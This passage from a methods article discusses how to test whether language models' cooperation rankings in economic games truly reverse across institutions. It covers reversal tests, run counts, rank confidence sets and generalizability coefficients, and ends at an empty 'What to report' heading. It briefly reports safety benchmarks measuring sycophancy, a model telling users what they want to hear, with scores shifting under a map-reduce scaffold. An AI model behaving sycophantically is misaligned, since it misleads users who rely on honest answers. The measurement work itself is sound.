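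Antisocial punishment can't be used as a predictor, because researchers can observe it only after they introduce punishment. But it was more common in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Researchers could have known both facts in advance, so something other than the baseline score may predict how people respond to an institution. A short trial under the actual rule also helps predict later behaviour. Groups that gave one token more in the first period with punishment gave about 0.8 tokens more over the other nine, after allowing for how much they punished.

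The evidence for a cooperative phenotype concerns individuals, so these results don't contradict it. A student who gives more than her classmates at baseline might still do so when punishment is allowed, even if her city's average barely changes. But testing a model in self-play is more like comparing cities, because the group's score also depends on how the model punishes, which can't be observed in a game without punishment.

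### Similar scores, opposite responses

A model can also come close to human cooperation in one setting but respond to a change in the opposite way to people. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large human experiment in which each player played a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours in a network. They tried nine open models on a regular grid and chose a version of Llama 4 because its average cooperation was closest to that of people. They then compared fixed neighbours with neighbours that changed every round. The table gives average cooperation in per cent.

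| Network | Players | Fixed neighbours | Changing neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | People | 36.8 | 29.2 |
| Regular grid | Llama 4 | 29.1 | 23.8 |
| Uneven network | People | 40.5 | 32.2 |
| Uneven network | Llama 4 | 31.4 | 36.1 |

On the grid, people and the model both cooperated less when neighbours changed. On the uneven network, where some players had many more neighbours than others, people's cooperation fell by 8 points and the model's rose by 5, taking the model from 9 points behind people to 4 ahead. The paper describes a single run of the simulation for these conditions, so the reversal needs to be replicated. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also found that the model adjusted to its neighbours' previous moves differently from people, which could explain why the two responded differently despite similar average cooperation.

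Even a model's response to one rule may not predict its response to a closely related one. Teo found that his Qwen models cooperated more when the end of the game was uncertain than when it was fixed, as players worried about retaliation would. But they did not defect in an announced last round, after which nobody could retaliate.

### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, researchers have to forecast results they did not use to build the forecast. They would score models on several baseline games, fit a prediction rule using some of the models and institutions, and publish forecasts for the rest before testing them.

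The forecast has to be tested on some models that weren't used to make it. Leaving out one model while keeping its close relatives isn't enough, since Kumar and colleagues' list includes several pairs of ordinary and reasoning versions with the same weights. Leaving out a whole family at a time would be safer. The forecast also has to be more accurate than simply assuming that a new model will behave like the average of the other models under that institution. If punishment usually produces 80% cooperation, a forecast of 80% may be accurate without using the new model's baseline.

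The test must also include some institutions that were not used to fit the prediction rule. A rule fitted only to behaviour under punishment, for example, could fail with contracts. Nobody knows the average under an untested institution in advance, so researchers should score the forecast on the gaps between models. To count as predicting the ranking, the forecast must be more accurate than assuming that every model will match the eventual average.

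To test whether baseline scores predict how models respond to a new rule, researchers should use them to forecast each model's change and check whether those forecasts are more accurate than assuming the average change for every model. An institution may help every model, as the immediate return of the catch did for all four families in the fishery experiment, but the baseline scores may not predict which will benefit most. Researchers also need one set of baseline runs for making the forecast and another for calculating the change. If they use the same runs for both, low baselines will appear to predict large responses, because unusually low scores tend to rise on the next run even if the rules stay the same.

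Kumar and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could already try to predict how much each of the 41 models takes when sanctions are available from its baseline score. They could fit the prediction on all but one model family, test it on that family, and repeat this for each family. This would test the prediction on new models, but with only one added institution. CoopEval has five institutions but only six models, two of which are versions of Gemini 3 Flash.

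## When is a change in ranking more than noise?

A change in ranking is more than noise when the data show that one model's true score is higher than another's in one condition and lower in a different condition. A swap in their average scores is not enough evidence, because two models with equal true scores in each condition would still swap places half the time by chance.

Models with different true scores can also appear to swap places. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested coding agents on the same 500 programming tasks ten times in each of twelve configurations. Within each configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was often around 1.5 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a model that is truly two points better than another will score lower in 17% of single-run comparisons.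 If it is two points better in each of two conditions, the two models will appear to swap places 29% of the time with one run of each model per condition.

CoopEval compared six models in six conditions. That gives 15 pairs of models and 15 pairs of conditions, so there are 225 chances for a reversal, where two models change order between two conditions. The average earnings published by Tewolde and colleagues contain 109 reversals. If all six models had been equally good in every condition, the expected number would have been 112.5. Some of the differences between models are probably real, since Claude earned more than GPT-4o in all six conditions. But chance alone would produce about as many reversals, so their number can't be evidence that the ranking depends on the condition.

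### Testing for an interaction and testing for a reversal

An interaction is the difference between two leads, so it includes the chance error in both. If every cell has the same number of runs and similar variation between runs, the interaction has twice the variance of a single lead, so its standard error is about 1.4 times as large.

A reversal is a stronger claim because it requires evidence that one model leads under the first set of rules and the other model leads under the second. The table shows three invented results. Each lead has a standard error of 5 points, so the interaction has a standard error of 7.1. A negative lead means A is behind.

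| A's lead in condition 1 | A's lead in condition 2 | Interaction | Interaction ÷ standard error | What the data establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 0.6 | No interaction or reversal |
| 20 | −2 | 22 | 3.1 | An interaction |
| 15 | −15 | 30 | 4.2 | An interaction and a reversal |

In the first row, A's lead is statistically significant in condition 1 (2.4 standard errors) but not in condition 2 (1.6). The two leads are almost the same, so it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the institution changed the comparison. Medical researchers make the same mistake when they conclude that a drug works differently in two groups of patients because its effect is significant in only one. The tutorial *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* recommends testing the difference between the effects directly. In the second row, the institution clearly affects the two models differently,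 but B's lead of 2 points in condition 2 could easily be chance.

In 1985, the statisticians Gail and Simon published a test for reversals in clinical trials, where a treatment may help some patients and harm others. For a comparison of two models, the conditions take the place of the groups of patients. The test has four steps:

1. Divide A's lead in each condition by its standard error and square the result.
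2. Add up the squares for the conditions where A is ahead, and separately for those where it is behind.
3. Take the smaller of the two sums. It is zero if A is ahead everywhere or behind everywhere.
4. Compare it with a critical value, which is 2.71 for two conditions at the 5% level.

In the third row of the table, both sums are 9, above the threshold of 2.71, so the reversal is established. In the second row, the sums are 16 and 0.16, and 0.16 is far below the threshold. Since 2.71 is the square of 1.645, the test for two conditions requires the leads to be in opposite directions and each to exceed 1.645 standard errors. This is equivalent to two ordinary one-sided tests at the 5% level.

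Both leads must be statistically significant to count as a reversal, so researchers don't need a stricter threshold to account for running two tests. If there is no true reversal, at least one of the observed leads is actually zero or in the opposite direction, and the test of that lead gives a false positive at most 5% of the time. If the two models are equally cooperative in both conditions, the chance of falsely finding a reversal is 0.5%.

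The test often misses small reversals. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes it as biased and not very powerful. "Biased" means that a real but tiny reversal can have less than a 5% chance of being detected. With more than two conditions, a significant result shows only that there is a reversal between some pair of conditions, so researchers still have to test pairs to find it.

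In the messaging experiment by Buscemi and colleagues, the reversal between selfish copies of GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 is unlikely to be noise. GPT-4o cooperated more than Claude with English messages (14% versus 2%) and far less with decimal numbers. Even if the two decisions in each game count as only one observation, chance would produce a gap as large as the English one about 3% of the time, and one as large as the decimal one far less often. But this comparison was picked from a large experiment, which weakens the evidence.

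### Ideology scores in three languages

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied rankings of political views rather than cooperation. Five models each completed the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements, four times in each of three languages (English, Spanish and French). The answers place a model on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

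About 40% to 50% of the pairs of models swapped places when the language changed from English to Spanish or French. Pairs among five identical models would also swap 50% of the time on average, so this percentage doesn't show that language changes the ranking. Levy Yeyati and colleagues warn that some of the swaps involve models with nearly equal scores. On the English social scale, for example, GPT-4o and Mistral Large were 0.064 points apart.

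They also made a stricter count, which included only the reversals that appeared with both the official Spanish and French translations of the questionnaire and new ones made with DeepL, a machine translation system. Of the original 17 reversals, 13 remained. This count removes reversals that depend on one translator's wording. It gives less protection against chance, because both translations are compared with the same English scores. If the English runs happened to put two models in the wrong order, both translations could show a reversal that isn't real.

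The published averages and variances are enough to test each of the 17 reversals. Because each cell has only four runs, the standard errors are uncertain, so each lead has to exceed roughly 1.9 to 2.4 standard errors instead of 1.645. The last two columns of the table are calculated this way and do not appear in the paper.

| Comparison with English | Reversals (of 10 pairs) | Also with machine translation | Established in both languages | Meet both standards |
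|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, economic | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| French, economic | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Spanish, social | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| French, social | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 17 | 13 | 9 | 8 |

Nine reversals pass the statistical test, one of them narrowly. Eight of the nine also appear with the machine translation. With 40 comparisons at the 5% level, chance could produce up to two false reversals on average, so most of the nine are probably real.

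Five reversals in the stricter count fail the test. Two of them depend on reused English scores whose order is uncertain. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 each scored about 0.6 points higher than Qwen-2.5 on the English economic scale, with a standard error of 0.4. Both French versions put the GPT models below Qwen, which is a reversal only if the English order is correct. The other three reversals are on the Spanish social scale, where four of the five models scored within 0.31 points of one another.

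Even the eight best-supported reversals may depend on the wording of the English questionnaire. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded it, the economic scores of four models rose by 0.9 to 2.5 points, while the original English scores of all five models spanned only 1.4 points. They collected the reworded answers in a separate session, so wording may not explain the whole change. The statistical test only measures variation between runs of the same questionnaire, so more runs would not show whether a reversal holds under a new wording.

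### How many runs a reversal needs

Suppose that each run ends in either cooperation or defection. Model A's true cooperation rate is 60% in one condition and 40% in the other, and model B's rates are the opposite. A researcher wants each one-sided 5% test to have 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the true difference. The number of runs per cell is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [*p*A(1 − *p*A) + *p*B(1 − *p*B)] / (*p*A − *p*B)²

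Here *p*A and *p*B are the two models' cooperation rates. The number 1.645 sets the 5% error rate and 1.282 the 90% power. Each model's rate contributes 0.24 to the square brackets, and the difference of 0.2 squared is 0.04, so

*n* = 8.57 × 0.48 / 0.04 ≈ 103

The four cells need 412 independent runs in total, or 103 each. Each test then has a 90% chance of success, but the chance that both succeed is 81%. Raising that to 90% takes about 129 runs per cell. If the gap were halved, to 55% against 45%, each test would need about 424 runs per cell to keep its own 90% chance.

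Detecting the interaction alone would take 52 runs per cell at the same error rate and power. The interaction is 40 points, twice either lead, but its standard error is only 1.4 times that of either lead. An experiment can therefore be large enough to show that an institution affects two models differently but too small to show that it reverses their order.

With three binary runs per cell, the researcher would see the correct order in both conditions only 30% of the time, even though the reversal is real. A one-sided exact test can reach the 5% level only if one model cooperates in all three runs and the other in none. That would happen in both conditions about once in 460 experiments.

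CoopEval's averages are more reliable than three binary runs because most of them combine results from many sets of partners. The reputation averages don't, because all the models shared one pool. The largest changes in CoopEval's ranking occur in these reputation conditions, which have the fewest independent repeats.

A run with many rounds can also provide more information than a single yes or no. If a model's cooperation rate has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across runs, about 18 runs per cell are enough to detect a 20-point difference with the same power. But if each group settles into complete cooperation or complete defection, the researcher again needs 103 runs. A small pilot can provide a rough estimate of the variation. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend this kind of power calculation for choosing the number of runs.

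### Floors, ceilings and measurement scales

When cooperation rates are close to 0% or 100% (a floor or ceiling effect), models can be so close together that chance determines their order. Five of the six models were near the floor in CoopEval's baseline, and five of the six were near the ceiling in the public goods game with both kinds of message. Comparing such a condition with one where the models are far apart can produce many apparent reversals in ranking.

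A cooperation score of zero can also look more certain than it is. If a model defects in all three runs, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. Yet a model with a true cooperation rate of 63% would produce the same result 5% of the time. For 100 defections in 100 runs to be equally likely, the true cooperation rate would have to be only 3%.

Floors and ceilings are extreme cases of a more general problem, which is that equal differences on one measurement scale can be unequal on another. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a 100-kilometre drive. Driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed was 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it was 60 km/h.

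An ordinal interaction in cooperation rates can disappear when the scale changes. Suppose an institution raises model A from 75% to 90% and model B from 50% to 75%. A still leads, but by 15 points instead of 25, which is an ordinal interaction. Many statistical models of yes-or-no decisions replace percentages with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. The odds are the probability of cooperating divided by the probability of defecting. A's odds rise from 3 to 9 and B's from 1 to 3. Both triple, so both models' log-odds rise by the same amount, about 1.1, and the interaction disappears.

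Converting percentages to log-odds can't remove a reversal in ranking, because the model with the higher percentage always has the higher log-odds. If model A leads model B 60% to 40% in one condition and trails 40% to 60% in the other, it also leads and then trails on the log-odds scale, or on any other scale that keeps scores in order.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, made this argument about memory experiments. Psychologists measured how often people answered correctly, but wanted to know how much information those people had kept, and usually didn't know how the two were related. If more information always means more correct answers, a difference that changes direction on one scale also changes direction on the other, but a difference that only changes size on one scale may stay the same on the other. Knowing that the relationship follows an S-shaped curve doesn't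 help unless the exact curve is known. *The monotonic linear model* (2024) presents a statistical test for whether a change of scale could remove an interaction.

Whether the choice of scale matters depends on the claim. The owner of a platform that loses money each time an agent defects cares about the percentage, so a lead that shrinks from 25 points to 15 is a real change for them. A researcher who claims that B is more sensitive to the institution than A has to justify the choice of scale, because the percentage measures sensitivity only indirectly.

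Changing how cooperation is measured can remove a reversal in ranking. The reversal between GPT-4o and Grok in tokens given disappeared when any positive contribution counted as cooperation. This happened because that measure turns each decision into a yes or no before averaging, which is different from rescaling the averages.

### Hundreds of possible reversals

Testing all 225 possible reversals, each with a 5% error rate, could produce up to 11 false reversals on average. That would require many pairs of models to be far apart in one condition and exactly equal in another. If all the models were equal in every condition, the average would be about one.

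The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests. Each lead then has to exceed 3.5 standard errors instead of 1.645. In the example with rates of 60% and 40%, the number of runs needed per cell rises from 103 to about 276, or nearly 10,000 in total for six models and six conditions. Holm's procedure is slightly less demanding. It applies the strictest threshold to the strongest result, an easier one to the next, and so on, stopping at the first result that fails.

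A researcher can avoid correcting for many comparisons by predicting one reversal, from theory or an earlier experiment, before collecting the data. For example, in CoopEval, Gemini without reasoning earned less than Claude under reputation and more with contracts. A researcher who noticed this could test that pair again, with new runs in only four cells and no correction for the other 224 comparisons. The new test would have to exclude the old runs, because the researcher chose the pair for its unusual results in them.

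For readers who want the whole ranking, researchers can report a confidence set for each model's rank, meaning the range of ranks that the data can't rule out. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe the method and a software package that carries it out:

1. Estimate the difference between every pair of models, with its standard error.
2. Calculate confidence intervals wide enough that all of them contain the true differences at the same time with 95% probability. A computer simulation of the chance errors shows how wide they have to be.
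3. For each model, count how many others are clearly better and how many are clearly worse.
4. The model's best possible rank is one more than the number that are clearly better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are clearly worse.

Suppose that six models complete 100 independent binary runs each in one condition. The table gives invented cooperation rates in per cent.

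| Model | Cooperation rate | Clearly better models | Clearly worse models | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 62 | 1 | 2 | 2–4 |
| C | 58 | 1 | 2 | 2–4 |
| D | 55 | 1 | 2 | 2–4 |
| E | 30 | 4 | 0 | 5–6 |
| F | 15 | 4 | 0 | 5–6 |

Even E's 15-point lead over F is not quite enough to show that E ranks higher once the intervals allow for all 15 comparisons. If B finished second here and fourth in another condition, its true rank might not have changed. If its possible ranks in the other condition were only 5 and 6, it must have fallen behind at least one model that it had beaten. To keep the overall error rate at 5% across two conditions, the researcher can use 97.5% confidence in each.

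Overlapping rank sets don't prove that two models are equal, because there may have been too few runs to tell them apart. The sets also widen as more models are compared. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) found that a ranking of American areas by social mobility was fairly precise when it included only the 50 most populous, but much less informative when it included every area or used smaller ones. A leaderboard of a hundred models may therefore show little more than which are near the top and which are near the bottom.

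The method can account for scores that rise and fall together, as they may when models play in the same games. But the researcher has to estimate these correlations from repeated runs, and the general version of the method assumes large samples, so three or four runs per cell are too few.

### Pulling noisy scores towards the average

A hierarchical model is a statistical model that estimates all the cells together instead of treating each one separately. It pulls each cell's score towards an average, and pulls hardest on the cells with the least data. In a simple version, the weight given to a cell's own score is

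weight = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance due to chance)

The rest of the weight goes to the average. Suppose the average cooperation rate is 50% and true rates differ between cells with a standard deviation of 10 points. In a cell with three binary runs, the cell's own score gets a weight of about 11%, so an observed rate of 100% becomes an estimate of 56%. In a cell with 103 runs, the weight is about 81%, so an observed rate of 80% becomes 74%. The cell with three runs therefore ranks below the cell with 103, because three cooperative runs are weak evidence of an unusually high rate.

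The statistical model prevents a few lucky runs from dominating the ranking. It can also estimate the probability that each pair of language models truly switches order when the rules change, which is more useful than a list of significant and non-significant results. For example, it might give one apparent reversal a 95% probability and another 55%.

Those probabilities depend on what the researcher builds into the statistical model. If it gives every institution the same effect on all language models, it can't show a reversal, however strong the evidence is. If it allows interactions, the researcher has to estimate how large they usually are, which is difficult with only six language models and six conditions. The statistical model may also treat the institutions as more alike than they are. If most of them barely change the ranking but contracts really do reverse two language models, a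 hierarchical model will tend to pull the contract scores back towards the usual order, and with three runs per cell it may hide the reversal completely. More runs in the four cells concerned would give their own scores more weight and make a real reversal easier to see.

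## What design and what report would support a claim that one model is more cooperative?

To support the claim that one model is more cooperative, researchers need to have both models play whole games repeatedly, under several institutions and with several wordings of the instructions. They also need to report the result for every combination and state which institutions the claim covers. In the invented example below, fifty runs per model give a fairly reliable ranking under one named institution, but even a thousand runs under that institution provide little evidence about the ranking under others.

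### Building the experiment

Suppose researchers want to compare four models across six institutions (including the baseline), two games and five prompt variants. Each model plays all 60 combinations ten times, so each model plays 600 whole games. Longer games would not replace the repeated runs, because rounds within a game depend on one another.

A prompt variant has to reword the instructions without changing the task, which is easy to get wrong. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested five prompts on a multiple-choice exam for language models. One prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies broke off early. If those replies had been counted as wrong, differences between prompts would have made up 70% of the uncertainty in the score. Without the faulty prompt, they made up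 2.7%.

Each repeated run also has to generate a new reply. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had language models grade the same answers three times. At first, the service handling the requests returned a stored copy of an earlier reply in 99.8% of the repeats, which would have made the graders look perfectly consistent. Anand noticed because each reply carried an identification number.

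Every model should face the same partners. Scripted partners are the easiest to keep constant, but a simple script can't negotiate a contract or answer a message. For games that require either, researchers can use a fixed panel of partner models and have every tested model play each partner the same number of times. Games among copies of one model are also worth running, because a company may deploy many copies together. Their results belong in a separate table, since a model's score in those games also depends on how its copies play.

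Researchers should give the moves neutral labels and vary both the labels and their order. When Anand had models choose the better of two answers, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often if its answer came first. Random ordering removes such an effect over many runs, but in a cell with only ten runs, there is about a one-in-six chance that the cooperative move will come first in seven or more, so it is safer to put it first in exactly five.

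Researchers should test whether a model understands the payoffs by questioning a separate copy of it, because working out the payoffs might change how it plays. Models that answer wrongly should stay in the main results, since a buyer would be using a model that makes the same mistakes. A second analysis that excludes these models can show whether misunderstanding explains a low score.

Researchers should publish the outcome measure, the planned comparisons and the scoring rules before they collect any data. Otherwise, they could choose between the share of tokens given and the share of positive contributions after seeing which favours their hypothesis. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) registered such a plan for a large test of model safety. The plan didn't prevent mistakes, as the questions meant to test sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, turned out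 to test factual knowledge about AI. But the paper lists its departures from the plan, including the change to new questions, so readers can judge them.

### What a score consists of

For a single game, researchers can describe the score of one run as a sum:

score = mean + model + institution + prompt + their interactions + run error

Suppose that the overall mean is 55% and model A usually scores 5 points higher. Punishment adds 15 points for the average model, and one of the prompts takes away 2. Punishment works 12 points less well for A than for the average model, while the prompt suits A by 4 points. If there are no other interactions, A's expected score with that prompt and punishment is

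55 + 5 + 15 − 2 − 12 + 4 = 65%

If the run produces a score of 60%, the other −5 points are run error.

With only one run in the cell, nobody could be sure of that. The missing 5 points might be chance, or that prompt might make punishment less effective for A in particular, which would be a three-way interaction. A second run with the same settings would begin to separate the two. Hardy and Kim (2026) had the same limit in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, which compares language models' ratings of school lessons. Their analysis separates the effects of model, prompt, task and lesson, but it combines the four-way interaction with random noise. Anand collected three repeats per cell because measuring the noise requires more than one. One run per cell can still be enough to compare the models' averages over many cells, but not to establish what happens in any particular cell.

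Researchers who add institutions to the baseline one at a time, as CoopEval does, also can't see how those institutions affect cooperation in combination, and a real platform may combine several rules. The cooperation rates below, in per cent, are invented.

| Model | Baseline | Messages | Punishment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 50 | 90 |

A study that tests one rule at a time would fill only the first three columns. It would find A 20 points ahead with either rule alone, and adding the separate effects would predict 100% for A and 60% for B with both rules. But B actually leads by 20 points with both, because A needs only one rule, while B needs both. In the Hierarchical Game, the untested combination was a manager without messages.

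Testing every combination of five institutions, each present or absent, takes 32 conditions instead of six. A suitable fractional factorial design needs only 16, and researchers can still estimate the effect of each institution and the interaction between every pair, provided that interactions among three or more are negligible. Some combinations may make no sense and have to be left out, in which case it may not be possible to estimate all of these effects separately.

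### How much of a ranking would persist

The generalizability coefficient is the share of the observed differences between models that would persist if researchers drew the institutions, prompts and runs afresh. Specialists in educational testing developed the method to find out how far people's marks depended on who graded them. The differences are measured as variances, the squares of standard deviations. If *V* is a variance and *n* is the number of institutions, prompts or runs per cell, then

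coefficient = *V*(model) / [*V*(model) + error variance]

error variance = *V*(model × institution) / *n*(institutions) + *V*(model × prompt) / *n*(prompts) + *V*(run) / [*n*(institutions) × *n*(prompts) × *n*(runs)]

The average effects of institutions and prompts are missing from the formula because they don't affect the ranking.

Suppose that cooperation rates run from 0 to 1 and that the variances are 0.02 for models, 0.03 for the model-by-institution interaction, 0.01 for the model-by-prompt interaction and 0.04 for runs. These correspond to standard deviations of about 14, 17, 10 and 20 percentage points. The three-way interaction is zero. With one institution, one prompt and ten runs, the coefficient is

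0.02 / (0.02 + 0.03 + 0.01 + 0.004) = 0.31

A thousand runs raise it only to 0.33. They almost eliminate the run error, but the study still has one institution and one prompt, and another choice of either could favour different models. With six institutions, five prompts and ten runs per cell, the coefficient is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.005 + 0.002 + 0.0001) = 0.74

The table compares several designs. Its last column gives the minimum detectable difference, the smallest gap between two models' averages that would be statistically significant at the 5% level. Anand calculates this as 1.96 × √(2 × error variance).

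| Institutions | Prompts | Runs per cell | Runs per model | Coefficient | Minimum detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.31 | 58 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.33 | 55 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.38 | 50 |
| 6 | 1 | 10 | 60 | 0.56 | 35 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 30 | 0.71 | 25 |
| 6 | 5 | 10 | 300 | 0.74 | 23 |
| 12 | 5 | 5 | 300 | 0.81 | 19 |

Thirty runs spread over six institutions and five prompts give far more evidence about the general ranking than a thousand runs in one cell. Even the best design in the table could not establish that one model is generally 10 points more cooperative than another. Planning around the minimum detectable difference is also optimistic, because a study would detect a true gap of that size only about half the time. For a 90% chance of detection, the true gap would have to be about 1.65 times the minimum detectable difference.

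### Error that more data doesn't remove

Anand found a similar ceiling in benchmarks where one language model grades the answers of others. Graders differ in which models they favour, and extra questions don't remove that difference. On MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots, the coefficient could not exceed 0.60 with a single grader, however many questions it graded. With MT-Bench's usual 80 questions, the minimum detectable difference was 0.54 points on a scale from 0 to 5. All 17 MT-Bench improvements that Anand collected from published papers were smaller. The comparison is somewhat unfair to those papers, because Anand used general grading instructions, and graders distinguish models better with MT-Bench's own instructions.

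Researchers who ignore this kind of error report intervals that are too narrow. In Messing's tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that also accounted for the choice of prompt and grader.

When a study tests only one setup, more data can make its confidence intervals more misleading. Messing simulated a study that compared chatbots' answers using one grader and one prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, its 95% intervals contained the average over all graders and prompts only 78% of the time. The extra comparisons had narrowed the interval around the result for that grader and prompt, which differed from the average. Likewise, a thousand runs under one institution would narrow the interval around the result for that institution, even if the model's average cooperation across institutions was different.

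Correcting the intervals can leave a ranking with no clear order. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a leaderboard for AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The published intervals overlapped for 12 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for differences between the programs that connect the models to the computer, the intervals overlapped for all 16.

### Institutions are chosen, not drawn at random

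A statistician could object that the coefficient of 0.74 has no clear meaning. The formula treats the six institutions as a random sample from some population, but there is no list of all possible institutions to sample from, and researchers choose them because they are famous, easy to program or likely to work. CoopEval's five are all meant to make cooperation stable, so results under them provide little evidence about how models behave under rules that reward secrecy or rank players against one another.

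Messing treats prompts as a random sample, because many other wordings would have done as well, but treats the grading models as fixed, because researchers usually select them on purpose. The same reasoning suggests treating institutions as fixed. The claim then covers the average over those six institutions and no others, so the model-by-institution interaction becomes part of what the researchers want to measure. Its contribution to the average, 0.03 / 6 = 0.005, moves from the error to the model variance:

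(0.02 + 0.005) / (0.02 + 0.005 + 0.002 + 0.0001) = 0.92

The data are the same as before, but the coefficient is higher because the claim is narrower. Both coefficients are useful if the report states which claim each supports.

Researchers can also actually sample rules at random within one kind of institution. A punishment rule sets how much the punisher gives up, how much the target loses and how likely the punishment is to be applied, and a computer can draw all three at random from a stated range. The coefficient then describes punishment rules in that range. This test would be especially worthwhile for reputation, because CoopEval's ranking under reputation changed when the researchers altered the length of the history or the chance of another round.

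Where neither approach is possible, researchers can leave out one institution at a time and recalculate the ranking to see how much it depends on each. Anand's ceiling for MT-Bench was 0.60 with nine graders, three of which were included to test the method, including a deliberately weak one. Without those three, the ceiling was 0.80. A coefficient for cooperation would likewise depend on which institutions the researchers include.

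### The coefficient in a real experiment

Gringras estimated the coefficient for safety scores. The experiment tested six models on four benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into several steps. Here the scaffolds are comparable to institutions and the benchmarks to games. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

Five models had data in every cell, and their overall safety rates ranged from 66.8% to 80.5%. The generalizability coefficient was 0.251 (95% interval 0 to 0.879), so the best estimate is that a quarter of the variation between the models' averages would persist with other benchmarks and scaffolds. The true share could be anywhere from almost none to almost nine tenths. Gringras concludes that nobody should base the decision whether to release a model on one combined score.

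The interval is so wide mainly because there were only five models. Tens of thousands of answers can make each model's average precise without showing how much models in general differ. The estimate also varied with the analysis. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include the sixth model, and 0.00 before Gringras removed faulty records. The projected coefficient with eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks is 0.51, but this is only a rough guide because the estimate behind it is so uncertain.

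An interaction can also account for little of the variance even when individual models' scores change a lot. The model-by-scaffold interaction accounted for 0.5% of the variance, partly because each answer was scored as either safe or unsafe, and variation within cells made up most of the total. Yet one scaffold, map-reduce, had large and opposite effects on two models' sycophancy scores. It splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately and then combines the answers. With it, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4.

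Opus led GPT-5.2 by 6.5 points when the models answered directly but trailed it by 13.6 points with map-reduce. Opus remained slightly ahead of Llama. Some of the change relative to GPT-5.2 may come from scoring, since answers that the software couldn't read counted as failures. Over the three multiple-choice benchmarks, 5.7% of Opus's map-reduce answers were unreadable, compared with 0.9% of GPT-5.2's.

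### Matching the claim to the evidence

"More cooperative" can mean at least five things, and each needs different evidence. Chupilkin's artificial markets illustrate the differences, although their scores measure the percentage of possible gains from trade that was achieved, not cooperation. Sellers name prices in posted-offer markets, and buyers name them in posted-bid markets.

| Market rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
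|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 98.2 | 92.3 | 100.0 |
| Posted offers | 74.8 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| Posted bids | 85.8 | 68.0 | 59.8 |
| Continuous double auction | 89.1 | 80.4 | 35.2 |
| Bargaining in pairs | 57.1 | 54.4 | 81.0 |
| Average | 81.0 | 72.7 | 68.8 |
| Lowest | 57.1 | 54.4 | 35.2 |

One possible claim is that a model does better under a named institution, for example that Gemini does better than GPT-5 when traders bargain in pairs. This claim depends on only two cells, one for each model under that institution. It takes the least data to support, and it is the claim a buyer needs if the rules are already settled. In the invented example, ten runs with one prompt give a coefficient of 0.78 for a ranking under the tested institution, compared with 0.31 for a ranking under institutions in general. Fifty runs spread over five prompts raise the coefficient for the tested institution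 to 0.95.

Which model is more cooperative on a weighted average can depend on the weights. With equal weights on the five rules, GPT-5 leads Gemini by 12 points, but Gemini leads if bargaining has more than 47% of the weight and the other four rules share the rest equally. Researchers should therefore set the weights before they see the results, preferably according to how often users will encounter each rule.

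A claim that one model is more cooperative in every tested institution requires a statistically significant lead in each one. GPT-5 has a higher average than GPT-5 mini in all five institutions, but its smallest lead, 2.7 points in bargaining, could well be due to chance with ten markets per cell. The claim also becomes harder to support with each institution that researchers add.

GPT-5 is more cooperative in the worst case if its lowest average across the six institutions is higher than that of either other model. A regulator may care most about this comparison, but the lowest of several estimates tends to fall below the model's true lowest score. If a model truly cooperates 60% of the time under all six institutions, and each estimate has a standard error of 5 points, the lowest of the six will average about 54%. With fewer runs, the standard error is larger and the lowest estimate will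 average even less. Researchers can avoid this bias by using half the runs to find each model's worst institution and the other half to measure its score there.

Gemini is more responsive than GPT-5 to a move from a call market to a double auction, losing 64.8 points where GPT-5 loses 9.1. This is a claim about the interaction between model and rules, and it does not imply that either model is better. A model that cooperates much more when a platform introduces fines may also cooperate much less when the platform removes them.

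A claim that two models are equally cooperative needs its own test, because a small study will often miss a real difference. Researchers have to choose the largest gap they would consider unimportant, then show that the true gap is smaller. Gringras set this margin at 2 points. Two of the scaffolds each lowered the combined safety score by 0.8 points. These changes were statistically significant but clearly within the margin.

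### What to report

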